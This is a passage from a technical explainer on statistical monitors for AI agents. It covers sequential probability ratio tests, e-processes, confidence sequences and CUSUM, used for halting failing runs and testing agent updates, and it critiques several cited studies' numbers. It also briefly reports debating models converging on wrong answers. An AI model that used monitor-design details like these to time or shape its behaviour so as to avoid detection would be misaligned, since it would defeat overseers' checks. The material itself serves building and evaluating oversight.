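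To get the two distributions, Morandi ran 40 questions from each of two benchmarks and fitted one curve to the scores of debates that ended in a wrong answer and another to the scores of those that ended in a right one. The test then covered 200 other questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

| | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
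|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, single vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K, SPRT | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU, single vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU, SPRT | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32 |

On GSM8K, the SPRT cut the number of calls by almost three quarters. But a single vote without debate used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate, so most of the reduction came from skipping debates that had no value. None of the differences in accuracy are statistically significant.

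On MMLU the test reached the eight-round cap on 99.5% of questions. The average agreement score was 0.95 in debates that ended wrong and 0.93 in debates that ended right, so each score carried almost no evidence either way and the sum rarely reached a stopping threshold. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) documents the behaviour behind this, in which debating models often talk one another into the same wrong answer. In that study, 17.4% of the agreed answers were wrong when debates on engineering questions stopped as soon as all the agents agreed. Morandi reads the MMLU result as the SPRT working correctly, since it did not reach a decision from scores that carried no information. That is fair, but the problem was already visible in the fitted curves before the test used twice as many calls as a fixed debate.

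The fitted curves are also unreliable. If the 40 calibration questions were about as easy as the test questions, they would include only two or three wrong debates for MMLU and perhaps one or none for GSM8K, which is too few to estimate the distribution of scores for failures reliably.

Morandi also simulated dependence between rounds. With independent scores, the false-alarm rate was 1.5%, far below the 5% target because of overshoot. It rose to 4.4% when the correlation between successive rounds was 0.41, and to 6.5% when the correlation was 0.6. The rate more than quadrupled and stayed near the target only because overshoot had made it so low to begin with, though Morandi takes the result as a sign of robustness.

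Stopping a debate has much milder consequences than halting an agent. Crossing either boundary ends the debate and returns an answer, so the worst outcome of stopping early is a poorer answer. Early acceptance is not a danger either, because the debate ends when the monitoring does and cannot go wrong afterward.

### Testing a new version of an agent

Other researchers count a whole run as one observation. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made it worse. The tester runs the agent repeatedly on the same task and marks each run pass or fail. The SPRT then compares an acceptable pass rate, such as 90%, with a lower one, such as 80%.

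In experiments with four models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, the SPRT reached a verdict after 22 runs, while the fixed-size test used 100. Bhardwaj presents this as a 78% reduction in runs at the same error rates. But every run passed. Each pass lowers the sum by the same amount, so the SPRT always reached the lower boundary after 22 runs, and the reported spread is zero. The experiment measured how many consecutive passes the SPRT needs to accept an agent. The pass rate never dropped, so the results don't show how often either test would miss a drop.

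The theoretical saving is smaller. For pass rates of 90% and 80%, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the formula in Bhardwaj's paper gives an average of about 54 runs to detect the worse agent, about half the 109 runs that Bhardwaj quotes for a fixed-size test. The paper's worked example gives an average of 34 runs for the same case, which does not match the formula.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the same idea to certifying that an agent is reliable, with whole sessions as observations. It estimates that telling a 95% success rate from an 85% one takes roughly 58 sessions with the SPRT and 184 with a fixed-size method. The comparison favors the SPRT, because the fixed-size method estimates any success rate to within ten percentage points, which is harder than choosing between two values. The paper then replaces the SPRT with a certificate that holds under arbitrary stopping, because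 a team might watch a dashboard and stop "when the number looks good". Wald's boundaries allow a team to check the results as often as it likes, but not to stop while the result is still between the boundaries and announce a pass.

The SPRT suits whole runs better than individual steps because each run starts afresh. Independence between runs is therefore a reasonable assumption, unless the provider caches answers or updates the model partway through the series. The lower boundary is also useful here because it can end an expensive series of test runs early. But the result applies to a version of the agent rather than a run in progress, and the false-alarm target limits how often a good version fails its test.

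## E-processes and the guarantee that holds at every step

With an e-process, as in the one-boundary test, the monitor compares a running number with 1/a, where a is the permitted false-alarm rate. The only requirement is that the number average no more than 1 over healthy runs, no matter when the monitor stops. The steps don't have to be independent, and the distribution of healthy scores doesn't have to be known.

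### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio for one step of the flag example is an e-value, because in a healthy run it averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1. A large e-value is evidence that the run is not healthy, because by Markov's inequality the probability that an e-value reaches 20 in a healthy run is at most 1/20.

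An e-value is defined for a single look at the data. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) points out that a valid e-value for each step is not enough for a monitor that chooses when to stop. Suppose an e-value equals 10 on flagged steps and 0 on quiet ones, and averages 1 at any given step of a healthy run. A monitor that waits for the first flag will still always stop with a value of 10.

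A test supermartingale closes this loophole. It is a nonnegative process that starts at 1, and its expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. The running likelihood ratio in the flag example is a test supermartingale. After two opening flags the ratio is 9, and in a healthy run its expected next value is 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.

An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, as *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) notes, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. (Usage varies: Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, reserve "e-process" for supermartingales.)

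The difference matters when healthy runs can have different flag rates. Suppose the checker flags 10% of steps in healthy runs on ordinary tasks, 50% in healthy runs on tasks it handles badly, and 30% in failing runs. No test supermartingale can detect these failures, because its average growth per step is linear in the flag probability. If that growth is not positive at 10% or 50%, it cannot be positive at 30%.

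An e-process can detect failing runs. The monitor keeps two likelihood ratios, one comparing a 30% flag rate with 10% and the other comparing 30% with 50%, and reports the smaller. If the first step is flagged, the ratios are 3 and 0.6, so the monitor reports 0.6. In an ordinary healthy run, where the flag rate is 10%, the next reported value averages 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.79. This is higher than 0.6, so the reported value is not a supermartingale. But it never exceeds the ratio for the kind of healthy run in progress. That ratio averages at most 1 under any stopping rule, so the reported value does too. In a failing run both ratios eventually grow, and so does the reported value.

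### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville published the inequality behind these methods in 1939. If M_t is a test supermartingale or an e-process, then in healthy runs

P(M_t ≥ 1/a at some step t) ≤ a

To prove it, let the monitor stop at the first step where M reaches 1/a, or at step n if M has not reached it by then. This is a stopping time, so the value of M when the monitor stops averages at most 1. (For an e-process that is the definition. For a test supermartingale it holds because stopping only freezes the value, and a frozen value does not grow.) In runs where M reached 1/a, the value at stopping is at least 1/a, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Therefore

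1 ≥ expected value at stopping ≥ (1/a) × P(M reaches 1/a by step n)

Multiplying by *a* gives the bound for step *n*. The same bound holds for every *n*, so it also holds for an infinite run.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of checks or assume that the steps are independent. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once.

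### Betting against a healthy run

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) interprets a test supermartingale as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes all of their wealth at each step. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so large wealth is evidence against the null.

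For the flag example, let X be 1 if the checker flags the step and 0 if it does not. Before each step the monitor chooses a stake L, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by

1 + L(X − 0.1)

L can be anything from 0 to 10; above 10, a quiet step would make the wealth negative. At L = 20/9 (about 2.22), a flag multiplies the wealth by 1 + 20/9 × 0.9 = 3 and a quiet step multiplies it by 1 − 20/9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.778. The likelihood ratio is multiplied by the same factors, so the one-boundary version of Wald's test is equivalent to making this bet at every step.

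In the betting form, the expected factor at step t is 1 + L(p_t − 0.1), where p_t is the probability of a flag at that step given everything that has happened in the run so far. This factor is at most 1 whenever p_t is at most 0.1, so the steps need not be independent or have the same flag probability. The monitor can change L at every step, provided it sets L before it observes that step. X can also be a suspicion score between 0 and 1, as long as its conditional average in a healthy run is at most 0.1.

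That condition can still fail with agents. If a verifier keeps flagging the same harmless oddity, the probability of another flag after the first is far above 0.1, even in a healthy run. The designer can count only flags for new problems, or replace 0.1 with a higher probability on steps that follow a flag.

Variation between tasks is harder to notice. Suppose the checker flags 5% of steps in half of all healthy runs and 15% in the other half. The average is 10%, but a run with several early flags is probably from the second half, so its next step has more than a 10% chance of being flagged. A designer who measures only the overall flag rate of past healthy runs would miss this. The flag rate used in the bet has to be an upper limit for every kind of healthy run.

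### Choosing the stake

The guarantee holds for any permitted L, but detection depends heavily on it. The usual yardstick is the growth rate, the average change per step in the logarithm of wealth during a failing run. With a flag probability of 0.3, it is

0.3 × ln(1 + 0.9L) + 0.7 × ln(1 − 0.1L)

This is highest at L = 2.22. In general, when both hypotheses are single known distributions, the likelihood ratio has the highest growth rate of any bet, and statisticians call it log-optimal or growth-rate optimal. The investment world knows the same rule as the Kelly criterion. Dividing ln 20 = 3.00 by the growth rate gives a rough average number of steps to an alarm at a = 0.05, ignoring overshoot:

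| L | Growth per step | Approximate steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 25 |
| 2.22 | 0.154 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 114 |
| 6 | −0.085 | usually never |

A stake of less than half the best one delays the halt by about six steps. A stake a little more than twice the best one makes the monitor nearly useless, and at stakes above about 5.3 the wealth tends to shrink even though the run is failing. A low stake is therefore safer than a high one when the designer is unsure.

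We use the logarithm of wealth because it reflects what happens in a typical run, while a few runs with very large wealth can pull up the average. Average wealth in a failing run grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2L per step, which is largest at L = 10. But at L = 10, the first quiet step reduces wealth to zero, and the monitor can never recover. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The monitor would halt a failing run only if the first two steps were both flagged, which happens 9% of the time.

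A designer who doesn't know how often failing runs draw flags can use a mixture. The monitor splits its starting unit among several accounts, each with its own stake, and adds up their wealth. The total is still a test supermartingale. With four equal accounts, the total is at least a quarter of what the best stake alone would have earned, so the alarm comes no later than when that stake alone would have reached 80. If one account uses a stake of 2.22, the extra delay in the flag example is at most about ln 4/0.154 = 9 steps, which is small for a 200-step run but serious for a 20-step run.

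Another option is to adapt the stake to the flags seen so far. A method called GRAPA uses the stake that would have grown fastest on the past steps of the run. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives a cheaper approximation, aGRAPA:

L = (average so far − m) / (variance so far + (average so far − m)²)

where m is the healthy limit, here 0.1, and a cap keeps L in the permitted range. *M-estimation with e-statistics* (2026) reports that the two methods perform equally well in practice. The flag example is an exception. Once the monitor has learned that the flag rate is 0.3, the approximation settles at L = 0.2/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.8, where the growth rate is only 0.104. It assumes that each bet changes the wealth only slightly, but here a good bet triples it after a flag. For yes/no flags the exact formula is just as short: (average so far − 0.1)/0.09.

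Adaptive stakes can also be too large early in a run. If the first step is flagged, the average so far is 1, the exact formula gives a stake of L = 10, and the next quiet step reduces the e-process to zero permanently. Adding a few imaginary past steps to the average avoids this.

Wealth may stay low because the stake is small rather than because the run is healthy. Chugg and colleagues mention the extreme case of a bet that always pays back exactly what it cost (L = 0 here), which keeps the wealth at 1 whatever the agent does.

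### Conservatism over short runs

The main objection to the threshold 1/a is that it is too strict for short runs. On 20-step tasks, the one-boundary test, which halts at a wealth of 20, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.1% when 5% was allowed, and it missed 38% of failing runs. Ramdas and colleagues call Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice, with overshoot as the main source of looseness. This is fair for long monitoring, but short runs have a larger source of looseness.

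de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replace the inequality with an equation. For a test supermartingale, a threshold b and a run of N steps, averages over healthy runs satisfy

1 = b × P(reach b by step N) + overshoot + expected decrease + leftover wealth

Overshoot is averaged over all healthy runs, with runs that never reach b counted as zero. Expected decrease is nonzero only if the bets lose money on average, for example because the true flag rate is below 0.1. Leftover wealth is the wealth at step N averaged over all healthy runs, with runs that reached b counted as zero. The proof follows the earlier one but keeps these three quantities, which the inequality leaves out.

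For the flag example with b = 20 and N = 20, the equation is 1 = 0.42 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.38. Leftover wealth, at 0.38, is the largest source of slack. When the wealth is a likelihood ratio, this term equals the share of failing runs that the monitor misses, which is the 38% given above. A monitor that misses many failures therefore leaves much of its false-alarm allowance unused.

If the run length has a fixed limit, the designer can lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate up to that limit is just under a. The first two comparisons below come from de la Peña and colleagues, with each observation a yes or a no:

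| Probability of yes, failing against healthy | Length | Threshold | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 against 0.5 | 150 | 20 | 2.95% | 64.0% |
| | | 13.15 | 4.99% | 71.3% |
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 3.50% | 99.96% |
| | | 16.66 | 4.88% | 99.97% |
| 0.3 against 0.1 (flag example) | 20 | 20 | 2.1% | 62% |
| | | 9.5 | 4.9% | 70% |

The lower threshold helps most when failures are hard to distinguish in the time available. In the second comparison, nearly every failure already crosses 20, so lowering the threshold gains almost nothing.

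The designer gives up the guarantee beyond the chosen length. If a run in the flag example continues past step 20 with the threshold at 9.5, Ville's inequality only limits the false-alarm rate to 1/9.5, or 10.5%. An operator can therefore use a lower threshold only by enforcing a hard cap on steps, not merely by expecting runs to be short. A high cap removes most of the benefit. For a test of whether a data stream has changed, de la Peña and colleagues estimated a threshold of 11.2 for 200 observations and 17.7 for 2,000.

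A smaller improvement is possible without any limit on length. The chance of ever reaching the threshold b is at most the chance of reaching it by step N plus the leftover wealth divided by b. For the flag example, this bound is 2.1% + 0.38/20 = 4.0%, so a threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate below the allowed 5%. In an example with exponentially distributed data, de la Peña and colleagues show that lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% over unlimited time. Detection then takes 6.9% fewer observations on average.

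All of these calculations require the distribution of wealth in healthy runs, but the plain threshold 1/a does not. If the null hypothesis covers many distributions, the lower threshold must be valid for each of them. In the flag example it is, as long as L is fixed, because independent flags at exactly 0.1 are the worst case. Lower flag probabilities can only remove flags, and fewer flags mean less wealth at every step. This argument fails for adaptive stakes, because an extra early flag can worsen later bets.

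The threshold can instead be set by simulating healthy runs, but simulation introduces its own error. In the comparison of 0.9 with 0.5, de la Peña and colleagues simulated two million healthy sequences and counted how many crossed each threshold. This gave a threshold of 14.29, which is too low to keep false alarms within 5%. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) take the highest wealth in each of a set of independent healthy sequences, then choose the threshold from these values using a rank rule that accounts for the limited number of sequences. Their threshold also applies only up to a fixed length.

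Another reply to the objection is to keep the threshold at 1/a and change the bets. Log-optimal betting is best for long sequences and small a, but Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* that it ignores any preference about when the alarm comes. Suppose a run is about to take its last step and the wealth is 5. At L = 2.22, a flag would raise the wealth only to 15, too low for an alarm. At L = 3.34, a flag would raise it to 20, enough for one. Switching to the larger bet keeps the test valid because the monitor switches before seeing the step. In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) prove that under certain conditions a monitor that has fallen behind should bet more than the log-optimal amount, and one that is ahead should bet less.

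Clerico and colleagues show that if only detection by a deadline counts, and both hypotheses are single distributions, the best e-process comes from the most powerful test at that deadline, which is the classical fixed-length test. Taga and colleagues cite a construction by Koning and Van Meer that makes such a test valid under continuous checking without losing power. At every step, the monitor calculates the probability that a healthy run with the record so far would fail the final test, and divides it by the same probability at the start of the run.

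In the flag example, the final test fails a run with five or more flags in 20 steps, and the construction halts the run at its fifth flag. This stops 4.3% of healthy runs and 76% of failing ones, the same as a single check at step 20, but most of the alarms come earlier. If each missed run counts as 20 steps, a failing run lasts 15.4 steps on average under the fifth-flag rule, compared with 14.7 with the threshold at 20 and 12.6 with it lowered to 9.5. The fifth-flag rule catches the most failures, but an operator who worries about the harm done before the halt would choose the threshold of 9.5. Clerico and colleagues allow for such preferences by giving each alarm a reward that shrinks with time.

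### Posterior probabilities and repeated p-values

At most 5% of healthy runs ever reach a wealth of 20. This does not mean that a run with that wealth has a 95% probability of failing, because that probability also depends on how common failures are. If 1% of runs fail and the wealth is the likelihood ratio, a wealth of 20 raises the odds of failure from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

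A Bayesian operator would instead use a rule such as the one given by Polson and colleagues, which sets the threshold to the prior odds that a run is healthy multiplied by the harm of a false halt relative to that of a missed failure. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 9 when 10% of runs fail and 99 when 1% do. A threshold of 9 guarantees a false-alarm rate of only 11%, while raising it to 99 guarantees 1% but means the monitor detects far fewer failures. Ville's threshold accounts for these harms and the base rate of failure only through the choice of a.

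The two approaches also differ when there are several kinds of healthy run. The Bayes factor, the Bayesian counterpart of the likelihood ratio, averages over the kinds using prior weights, and *E-values* (2019) notes that the result need not be an e-value. With equal weights on the 5% and 15% flag rates described earlier, the false-alarm limit holds on average over the two kinds, but the false-alarm rate for the 15% kind can exceed it. An operator might accept that if the two kinds are sure to be equally common in future tasks.

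An ordinary p-value recalculated at every step fails in the same way as a confidence interval recalculated that often. The reciprocal of the highest wealth so far is a p-value that stays valid under continuous checking. It ever falls to 0.05 in at most 5% of healthy runs. However, it takes more evidence to reach a given threshold. Five flags in 20 steps give an ordinary p-value of 0.043, but the likelihood ratio at that point is 5.6, and its reciprocal is 0.18.

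An ordinary p-value can be invalid even if researchers analyze the data only once. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial planned for 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1. If the researchers' boss would have paid for 30 more patients after a slightly more promising result, the p-value is invalid, even though the trial stopped as planned. An operator who lets borderline runs continue for extra steps creates the same problem. With an e-process, the monitor keeps betting its accumulated wealth during the extra steps, and the threshold of 1/a remains valid.

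## Confidence sequences

An e-process tests whether a run is healthy. A confidence sequence estimates a quantity, such as the share of steps that a checker flags, by giving an interval after every observation. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by the requirement

P(θ is in I_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − a

where θ is the true value, I_t is the interval after t observations and a is the permitted error. Ordinary intervals have this coverage only at a single t fixed in advance.

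The intervals in a 95% confidence sequence must all contain the true value at once with at least 95% probability. Howard and colleagues show that this requirement is equivalent to 95% coverage at every stopping time, and even at a moment picked in hindsight. An operator can therefore search a finished run for the step where the interval looked worst, and that interval still has 95% coverage. The operator can also keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, which gives an interval that never widens and still has 95% coverage.

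### Keeping every value that survives a test

A confidence sequence can be built by running one e-process for each possible value of θ, with that value as its null hypothesis. After each observation, the confidence set contains the values whose e-process has never reached 1/a. The set excludes the true value only if that value's e-process reaches 1/a, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most a. The other e-processes can't cause an error, so running infinitely many of them needs no correction for multiple testing. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* cites a proof that this method can match or improve on any other confidence sequence.

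For yes/no flags there is a convenient e-process, one of several that Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use. To test a flag rate m, it averages the likelihood ratios of all rates from 0 to 1 against m. After k flags in t steps, this comes to

wealth against m = 1 / ((t + 1) × P(exactly k flags in t steps, at rate m))

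Suppose that 9 of the first 30 steps are flagged. If the flag rate were 0.1, the probability of exactly 9 flags would be 0.00157, so the wealth against 0.1 is about 21. Because this exceeds 20, the 95% confidence sequence excludes 0.1. The remaining rates range from just above 0.10 to 0.57.

Most betting versions have no such formula and need a search over a grid of candidate values. The search takes little compute for one rate, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of rates estimated together (Cho, Gan and Kallus, 2024, *Peeking with PEAK*). With some betting rules, the values not ruled out can also have gaps between them. Cho and colleagues avoid both problems by making the stake proportional to the distance between the average so far and the value being tested.

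### A formula for scores between 0 and 1

If the observations are scores between 0 and 1, with the same average given everything earlier, there is a closed formula called the normal mixture. It averages e-processes whose stakes follow a normal distribution, and a parameter ρ² sets how widely the stakes are spread. The interval extends to each side of the running average by

½ × √[ (tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln((tρ² + 1)/a²) ]

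If t = 100, a = 0.05 and ρ² = 0.1, then tρ² + 1 = 11, t²ρ² = 1,000 and ln(11/0.0025) = 8.39, so the half-width is ½ × √(0.011 × 8.39) = 0.152. Hoeffding's interval, the standard one for bounded data at a single time fixed in advance, has a half-width of √(ln(2/a)/(2t)) = 0.136. The confidence sequence, which stays valid when checked at every step, is therefore 12% wider here.

| Observations | Normal mixture, ρ² = 0.1 | Hoeffding, one look |
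|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.578 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 0.365 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

With ρ² = 0.1, the extra width is proportionally smallest at around 80 observations. The larger ρ² is, the earlier this point comes. Howard and colleagues stress that tightening the sequence at some times always loosens it at others, so the designer has to choose where to make it tight.

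Hoeffding's interval is wide, so it is a lenient standard for judging the width of a confidence sequence. The usual large-sample interval is narrower, with a half-width of at most 0.098 after 100 observations. Howard and colleagues built a confidence sequence that stays less than twice as wide as the large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

### Why the flag example takes 58 steps

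Suppose a failing run has flags on exactly 30% of its steps, and the monitor halts it when the whole interval lies above the healthy rate of 0.1. The half-width must fall below 0.2, which takes 58 steps even with the best choice of ρ². The likelihood ratio needs about 20 steps.

About half of the difference comes from variance. The normal mixture must be valid for any scores between 0 and 1, so it assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25. Flags that appear on 10% of steps have a variance of only 0.09, so observing a 30% rate is stronger evidence against a 10% rate than the formula implies. A bet designed for a rate of exactly 0.3, but sized for the worst-case variance, grows by 0.08 per step instead of 0.154 and needs about 37 steps.

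The rest comes from not specifying an alternative. The likelihood ratio is tuned to a rate of 0.3, while a confidence sequence must also work for rates such as 0.15 or 0.8. A normal mixture that tests only for rates above the healthy one takes 49 steps. Testing for rates below it as well, which is no use for a halting monitor, raises this to 58.

On tasks of 20 steps the difference is drastic:

| Method, at 95% | Steps to exclude 0.1 | Healthy runs halted | Failing runs halted |
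|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, 0.3 against 0.1 | 20 | 2.1% | 62% |
| Confidence sequence from averaged likelihood ratios | 30 | 2.2% | 50% |
| Normal-mixture confidence sequence | 58 | under 0.01% | 7% |

So the normal mixture is a poor halting rule for short runs. The averaged likelihood ratios do much better because they use the exact distribution of yes/no flags, even though they are also two-sided and assume no specific alternative.

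For scores that are not just yes or no, empirical-Bernstein sequences estimate the variance from the data rather than assuming it is 0.25. They add up the squared difference between each score and the average of the scores before it, and a larger total gives a wider interval. With one version that Kueffner and colleagues use, the half-width after 100 steps is about 0.11 if 10% of steps are flagged and about 0.17 if half are. The normal mixture's half-width is 0.152, so estimating the variance gives a narrower interval only when the variance is low.

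The tightest confidence sequences in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* use a separate adaptive bet for each candidate mean and also take advantage of lopsided data. Among data with the same average, yes/no data are the hardest case for the betting rule of Cho and colleagues. A verifier whose scores vary less than yes/no scores with the same average would let the monitor exclude wrong candidate means sooner.

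### Failure rates over many runs

Confidence sequences suit questions about how often an agent fails, or what average reward it earns, over many runs. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, the sequence from averaged likelihood ratios excludes 5% after about 300 runs, when its interval runs from just above 5% to 17%. The normal mixture would need about 1,080 runs, because the worst-case variance it assumes is even further from the true variance when failures are rare. An e-process that reached 20 would show that the rate had risen, but it would not estimate the new rate, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to withdraw the update.

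GLIDE applies this to deployed systems. It computes an empirical-Bernstein lower bound on the average failure rate over all batches of production data so far, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds a limit the user sets. Labelling failures by hand is slow, so GLIDE can also use many automatic labels and correct their average by their error on the human-labelled cases. The guarantee holds as long as the weight given to the automatic labels in each batch depends only on earlier batches.

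Large-sample approximations become an option with hundreds or thousands of runs. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced sequences whose width scales with the variance of the data, under much weaker assumptions about the data's distribution. Their coverage is approximate and becomes accurate as more data are collected before the first look.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, narrow these intervals further by giving up validity after a chosen maximum sample size, for instance by covering every look between run 500 and run 5,000. One version extends a constant number of standard errors to each side, as a continuous form of Pocock's design. The method suits a test campaign with a fixed budget but not a 20-step agent run, because the guarantee again depends on a large first sample.

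### Checking Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states, where each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. Kueffner and colleagues study the case where those probabilities are unknown. The task is to simulate the system and estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, to a required precision and with a stated confidence.

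Existing algorithms work in rounds. In each round, they collect samples, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and combine the intervals into lower and upper bounds on the answer. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithms collect more samples in another round. Kueffner and colleagues cite six papers whose algorithms use the full error allowance in every round, as if each round were the only one.

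The counterexample has two transitions on the way to the goal. The first succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, so the true answer is p. Suppose the algorithm has sampled the second transition so rarely that the interval for its probability is still 0 to 1. The bounds on the answer then run from 0 to U, the upper end of the first transition's interval. If the required precision equals p, the algorithm stops when U falls below p, and the bounds then exclude the true answer. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U eventually falls below p with probability 1, so an algorithm with a nominal confidence of 95% almost surely gives a wrong answer.

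The example is contrived, since it needs very lopsided sampling and a precision equal to the unknown answer. Kueffner and colleagues found no case where existing implementations based on Hoeffding's interval reliably fail, because that interval is so wide. The counterexample therefore invalidates the published proofs but doesn't show that the published results are wrong.

One earlier algorithm, from 2019, is sound, but it halves the error allowance in every round, which widens the intervals. If the rounds were evenly spaced, the intervals would never shrink to zero, because the penalty for the shrinking allowance would grow as fast as the amount of data. They shrink to zero only because each round is twice as long as the last.

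Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the error probability once, among all pairs of a state and an action, and run a confidence sequence for each pair. The estimates are then valid after every sample, so the algorithm can use them immediately to decide where to sample next. Their best method, ValueTest, tests whole distributions over the next state instead of estimating individual transition probabilities. It then takes the range of answers allowed by the distributions it hasn't rejected.

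They compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models. A score of 1 would mean that a method needed the fewest samples on every model:

| Method | Samples needed, relative to the best on each model |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Confidence sequences from averaged likelihood ratios | 1.5 |
| Betting version of empirical Bernstein | 1.8 |
| Separate rounds, with exact binomial intervals and slower spending of the error | 5.9 |
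| The 2019 algorithm | 50 |

ValueTest therefore needed about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 algorithm. Much of that gain doesn't require confidence sequences, since better intervals and a better division of the error alone lower the score from 50 to 5.9. The averages are rough because a method that timed out counted as needing twice as many samples as the worst method.

ValueTest still needs many samples. In a model of two stations sharing a network channel, estimating one probability to within 0.1 at 90% confidence took about 390,000 samples with the 2019 algorithm and 21,000 with ValueTest. A simulator can generate 21,000 samples before deployment, but a monitor could collect far fewer during a single run. The method also assumes that the transition probabilities never change.

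### When the failure begins late

A long healthy period outweighs recent signs of failure in a running average, as it does in a likelihood ratio for the whole run. GLIDE's documentation warns of this effect. If the flag rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 after 100 healthy steps, the lower bound of the 95% normal mixture takes about 113 more steps to rise above 0.1, compared with 58 if the run had been failing from the start. After 1,000 healthy steps, it takes about 300 more, and the running average is still only 0.146 at the time of the alarm. The intervals are correct throughout, but they describe the average over the whole history, not the current flag rate.

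GLIDE suggests averaging over only the most recent batches. That restores sensitivity, but each new window needs its own confidence sequence, with its own chance of error, and the designer has to guess the right window length.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, detect changes without having to choose a window. After every observation n, they build a new confidence sequence that runs backward through the data, from n to 1. After a change, the early intervals of this backward sequence estimate the current rate, because they use only the latest observations, while those of the ordinary forward sequence estimate the old rate. If nothing has changed, both sequences should contain the same true value, so the monitor raises an alarm when no value lies in every interval of both.

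If a change comes after enough healthy data, the limit on the average detection delay does not depend on when the change happened. Shekhar and Ramdas contrast this with a monitor that uses only the forward sequence and signals a change when two of its intervals do not overlap. That monitor's delay limit grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

The backward method's drawback is a weaker limit on false alarms. With the forward-only monitor, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a. The backward method starts a new sequence at every step, each with its own chance of error, and guarantees only an ARL of at least 1/(2a) − 3/2. At a = 0.05 that is 8.5 steps, which is too low to be useful, so the designer has to choose a much smaller a. At a = 0.001 the ARL is at least 498 steps. If the healthy rate of 0.1 is known, a backward normal mixture at that level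 detects the jump to 0.3 after about 112 steps, whether the jump came at step 100 or step 1,000.

A delay of 112 steps is too long for most single runs, though it may be acceptable for a stream of finished runs. In an example that Shekhar and Ramdas plot, the mean of normally distributed data rises by 0.4 standard deviations at observation 800, and the alarm comes 464 observations later. The delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. The method also has to build a new backward sequence at every step, and the computation grows with the length of the history.

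## CUSUM and failures that begin partway through a run

Suppose an agent in the flag example works properly for 200 steps and then starts to fail. By then, the log-likelihood ratio has fallen to about −23. At 0.154 per failing step, an e-process that started at step 1 takes about 171 more steps to reach the alarm threshold of ln 20 = 3.0, compared with about 19 if the agent fails from the start.

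To catch late failures sooner, the operator needs a monitor that can discard the loss.

### Resetting the sum at zero

The statistician E. S. Page proposed such a monitor in 1954. It is known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It adds up the same increments as the sequential probability ratio test, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

W = max(0, W + increment)

The monitor starts at W = 0 and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. If h = 3.0 and a run begins with two quiet steps, a flag, a quiet step and two more flags, W stays at 0 for two steps, then goes to 1.10, 0.85, 1.95 and 3.04, which triggers an alarm. Without the reset to 0, the two opening quiet steps would have lowered the final sum to 2.54, below the threshold.

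*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that W is also the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points for the failure. The monitor doesn't know when the failure began, so it uses the starting point that best fits the record. The recursion computes W without storing past observations.

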